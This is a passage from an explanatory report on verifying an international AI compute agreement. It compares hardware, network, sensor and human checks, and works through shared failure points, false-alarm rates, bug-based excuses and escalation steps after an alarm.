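| Security features in chips | Code and data inside the chip | The chip's designer, factory and signing key | Early versions exist but are probably hackable | 2 to 5 years |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The taps, and the computers that analyse the data | Hard technical problems remain | Several months to 3 years |
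| Analog sensors, with reruns of declared work | Power use, heat and radio emissions | The sensors, and the computers that do the reruns | Hard technical problems remain | Several months to 3 years |
| Whistleblower programmes | What staff choose to report | That somebody who knows will speak | Could start soon | Short |
| Interviews | What staff reveal under questioning | That people struggle to lie convincingly | Could start soon | Short |
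| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted messages, hacked computers | The agency's own sources | Already running | Little |

Harack and colleagues think that devices outside the chip might be ready after as little as several months of focused work, while new functions inside chips would take several years. Scher and Thiergart allow one to three years for adding a secure processor and a tamper-proof enclosure to existing chips, and two to five years for making more secure chips and replacing the old ones.

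Several months seems too optimistic for a whole fleet. Baker and colleagues point out that keeping the margin of error small may require a tap or sensor for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. The most thorough taps would also need changes to the fast links between chips, which are proprietary and hard to modify.

An early pact would therefore rely heavily on people. Large AI projects still involve many of them. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for its Gemini models. Baker and colleagues warn that these numbers could fall as AI takes over more of the engineering, which would leave fewer potential whistleblowers.

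### Checks that fail together

If three independent checks of the same claim each miss half of all violations, a violation escapes all three with probability 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or one in eight. But if all three use equipment from one compromised supplier, or depend on one bribed guard, the trick that defeats the first may defeat the others too, and the three together may still miss half of all violations.

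Most real cases fall between these two. In the table, each check still misses half of all violations, but some of the misses come from a weakness shared by all the checks, which makes them all fail at once.

| Chance that a shared weakness defeats every check | Violations missed by three checks | Violations missed by six checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 18% | 11% |
| 25% | 28% | 25% |
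| 50% | 50% | 50% |

If three checks share a weakness of 25 percent, doubling their number to six barely reduces the misses. Removing the shared weakness would cut the misses of the original three by more than half.

Baker and colleagues call their layers "largely independent", but several share points of failure. Taps and sensors both send their data to small trusted clusters for analysis, so an operator that corrupted those clusters could defeat both layers. The two layers also need the same kinds of seals, cameras and guards. The three layers that rely on people also share a weakness, because a state can assign the violation to a small team that it has vetted and keeps under surveillance.

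One layer can also interfere with another. If chips encrypt the data they exchange, a network tap cannot read it without the keys.

Harack and colleagues describe two technical schemes that states could run in parallel. One uses security features in existing chips and the other uses monitoring hardware in the network, so each has a different basis for trust. But both send their evidence to a neutral data centre for checking. If they shared a data centre, anyone who compromised it would defeat both schemes.

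Dependence between layers sometimes helps the inspector. An operator needs specialists to break a chip's security, and any of them might talk. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has only 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, even counting graduate students. Another interviewee said that changing an existing chip's design normally leaves a paper trail and needs several people's approval. An intelligence agency may employ experts unknown to outsiders, but it would still have to keep them all silent.

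States can also avoid depending on a single inspectorate. Under the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the United States and China would each run their own verification effort alongside the treaty's technical body, which could not withhold information from either of them. A corrupt official could do less harm, but each rival would see everything the body learned about the other.

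### How many alarms are real?

An inspector with several checks has to decide how many of them must flag a case before she raises an alarm. Suppose she has three independent checks, and each catches half of all violations and wrongly flags 1 percent of honest cases. If she raises an alarm after one flag, she catches 87.5 percent of violations and raises false alarms on about 3 percent of honest cases. If she requires two flags, she catches 50 percent of violations, and the false-alarm rate drops to about 0.03 percent.

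Even a test that wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of compliant days will produce about 37 false alarms a year if it is run daily at 100 compliant sites. The chance that any given alarm is real depends on how common cheating is. Suppose the test also flags half of the days on which a site is cheating.

If one of the hundred sites cheats all year, the test raises about 183 real alarms and 36 false ones, so an alarm is real 83 percent of the time. If only one of the sites ever cheats, and only for one year in a century, the average year has about two real alarms and 37 false ones, so an alarm is real only 5 percent of the time. Two governments could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same alarm without either making a mistake, because one suspects its rival of cheating more than the other does.

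In the second case, the inspector could learn a lot by waiting a week. A cheating site would almost certainly set off another alarm in that time, while an honest one would have a 0.7 percent chance of doing so. A second alarm would raise the probability of cheating from 5 percent to about 88 percent, and a quiet week would reduce it to less than 0.1 percent. But she would have to keep the first alarm to herself, or the operator might stop cheating for the week. The calculation also assumes that false alarms are independent, but a broken sensor can set one off every day.

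### Fraud, fault or bug?

When an inspector reruns a job and gets a different result, she knows something is wrong but not what. The operator may have falsified the record, a chip may have made an error, or the software on either side may contain a bug. A cheating operator that knows which faults are common can blame one of them when caught.

Governments have misread ambiguous technical evidence before. In 2002 the CIA judged that aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were meant for uranium centrifuges, but experts at the US Department of Energy thought they were for artillery rockets. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators concluded that rockets were the better explanation.

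Known error rates make some excuses for an alarm less plausible. Baker and colleagues cite two studies that found at most about 30 random memory errors per billion hours of a device's operation. If the inspector checks 3,000 records that each cover one chip for one hour, the chance that such an error affected any of them is about 1 in 11,000. AI chips have much more memory than the devices in those studies, but even at a hundred times that error rate, the chance would stay below 1 percent.

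Bugs can hide cheating better because they can spoil many records. Suppose the inspector makes 3,000 checks a year on the fleet of 200,000 chips used in earlier examples, and known bugs make 0.1 percent of honest records fail. An honest operator would have about three failures a year. To keep the risk of a false accusation below 1 percent a year, the inspector has to wait for nine failures in a year before accusing the operator. A violation at the example pact's limit adds about twelve failures, so she would still catch it 96 percent of the time.

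If bugs spoil 1 percent of the records, an honest operator has about 30 failures a year, so the inspector has to wait for 44 before she raises an alarm. Her chance of catching the same violation drops to about 40 percent. An operator that plans to cheat therefore has a reason not to fix its bugs.

One remedy is a trial period before the rules take effect, in which both sides run the checks, record the errors and fix what they can. But the operator would have to reveal how often its machines fail, and Daley (2026) warns in *Proving the Negative* that outage patterns may show how reliable a country's computing is. The operator might also make its equipment fail more often during the trial to get a larger allowance for failures. The inspector could guard against this by trying to reproduce each claimed bug on her own machines, where a genuine bug should also appear.

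The inspector may also have to find out who cheated. A company could break the rules without its government knowing, or a cloud customer could do so without the provider knowing. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring providers and governments to report violations on their computers or territory. If a government doesn't report a violation it should have noticed, the inspector can take that as a sign that it was involved.

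### Steps after an alarm

Koopmanschap and Barten analyze detection but leave open what response would deter a violation. Baker and colleagues propose a series of increasingly burdensome steps for resolving ambiguous findings. The table lists these steps, with one split in two, and adds challenge inspections, which the draft treaty models on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

| Step | What it could settle | What it costs the operator |
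|---|---|---|
| Request for clarification | Misunderstandings and clerical errors | An explanation |
| Focused investigation | Whether closer checks of one site or activity find more | More test results about that site or activity |
| More detailed test results | Why a test failed | A few kilobytes of data, enough to expose an algorithm or some customer data |
| People reading the records | What the work really was | Its code, shown first to more of its own staff and finally to the inspector |
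| Challenge inspection | Whether a suspected building contains AI chips | A look inside a site that may be military |
| Precautionary pause | Nothing by itself, but it stops any violation on the paused machines | The use of its chips |

Arms control treaties have often handled the first step through a permanent commission of experts from both sides. The second has a precedent in nuclear inspections, where the IAEA sometimes responds to unclear findings by taking a new inventory of the whole plant. Baker and colleagues note that operators have a reason to keep careful records because such investigations are expensive. They also suggest partial penalties, because a state could otherwise commit many small violations, each of which remains slightly in doubt.

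*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspections as currently deployable, though they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. The same survey describes a much stricter standard that combines short-notice visits with hardware attestation, destructive tests of sample chips and continuous monitoring for deception. Its proposers did not consider it feasible yet.

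The bigger problem is time, because 100,000 H100s need three days to pass the example pact's limit and a commission may not be able to meet before then. Daley argues that detecting a run only after the operator has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning. He wants the parties to agree in advance on a fast challenge process and on graduated consequences, such as stricter inspections or the loss of market access.

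For a large fleet, the pause may have to come first. If each of the 37 false alarms stopped one site for three days, the hundred sites would lose only 0.3 percent of their working time. But a hostile inspector could raise false alarms to slow down a rival, so the pact would have to limit how often inspectors could demand a pause. Approval by several parties, which Baker and colleagues favour, would protect the operator but take time.

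### How much doubt is acceptable?

A government cannot calculate how much risk of undetected cheating it should accept. In the 1963 test-ban talks, Moscow offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Daley points out that neither number came from a seismologist. Both were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should live with.

Neither three nor seven inspections a year would have guaranteed that inspectors reached a secret test. Suppose seismometers had left 50 events a year unexplained and inspectors had chosen among them at random. If one of those events was a secret test, three inspections would have had a 6 percent chance of reaching it, and seven a 14 percent chance. If five were secret tests, the chance of reaching at least one would have been 28 percent with three inspections and 55 percent with seven. Inspectors would have improved these odds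 by choosing the most suspicious events, but a government could still have judged either number of inspections too low or sufficient.

Opponents of a test ban also had a real technical argument, which was that a country can muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. How well this works depends on the rock, the construction and the other traces the test leaves. Opponents assumed the conditions that best suited a cheat, while supporters stressed how hard the method would be to carry out. Daley expects the same dispute over AI, with some people treating every imaginable way to cheat as proof that no agreement can work.

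Daley's main argument is that better detection can make an agreement harder to reach. The operator fears that better software will also extract its secrets, so it hands over less. The inspector is then less certain, and critics at home demand stricter checks. Stricter checks require more access, which makes the operator more afraid of spying.

Harack and colleagues are more optimistic, and think a few years of serious effort could produce checks that also protect everyone's secrets. Baker and colleagues also think states could eventually become confident in such checks, but they set no date and say this depends on solving a long list of research problems.

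Daley's warning applies most to checks that give the inspector raw data, such as power readings or interviews. It applies less to a sealed audit room, because better software inside the room doesn't increase the number of bits that leave it. That is a good reason to build one, but an intelligence agency could still combine the room's verdicts with satellite pictures, job advertisements and scientific papers.

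The "few years" in the optimistic estimate begin only when governments start serious work. Baker and colleagues found that as of early 2025, most of the research problems they list were receiving little or no attention. The exceptions they mention were $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for research on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees and an expected $2 million to $10 million more for related hardware. In nuclear arms control, an international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later became part of the monitoring system for the 1996 test-ban treaty. Daley thinks there isn't that much time for AI verification and proposes short rounds of joint tests, which unofficial groups could begin before governments negotiate.
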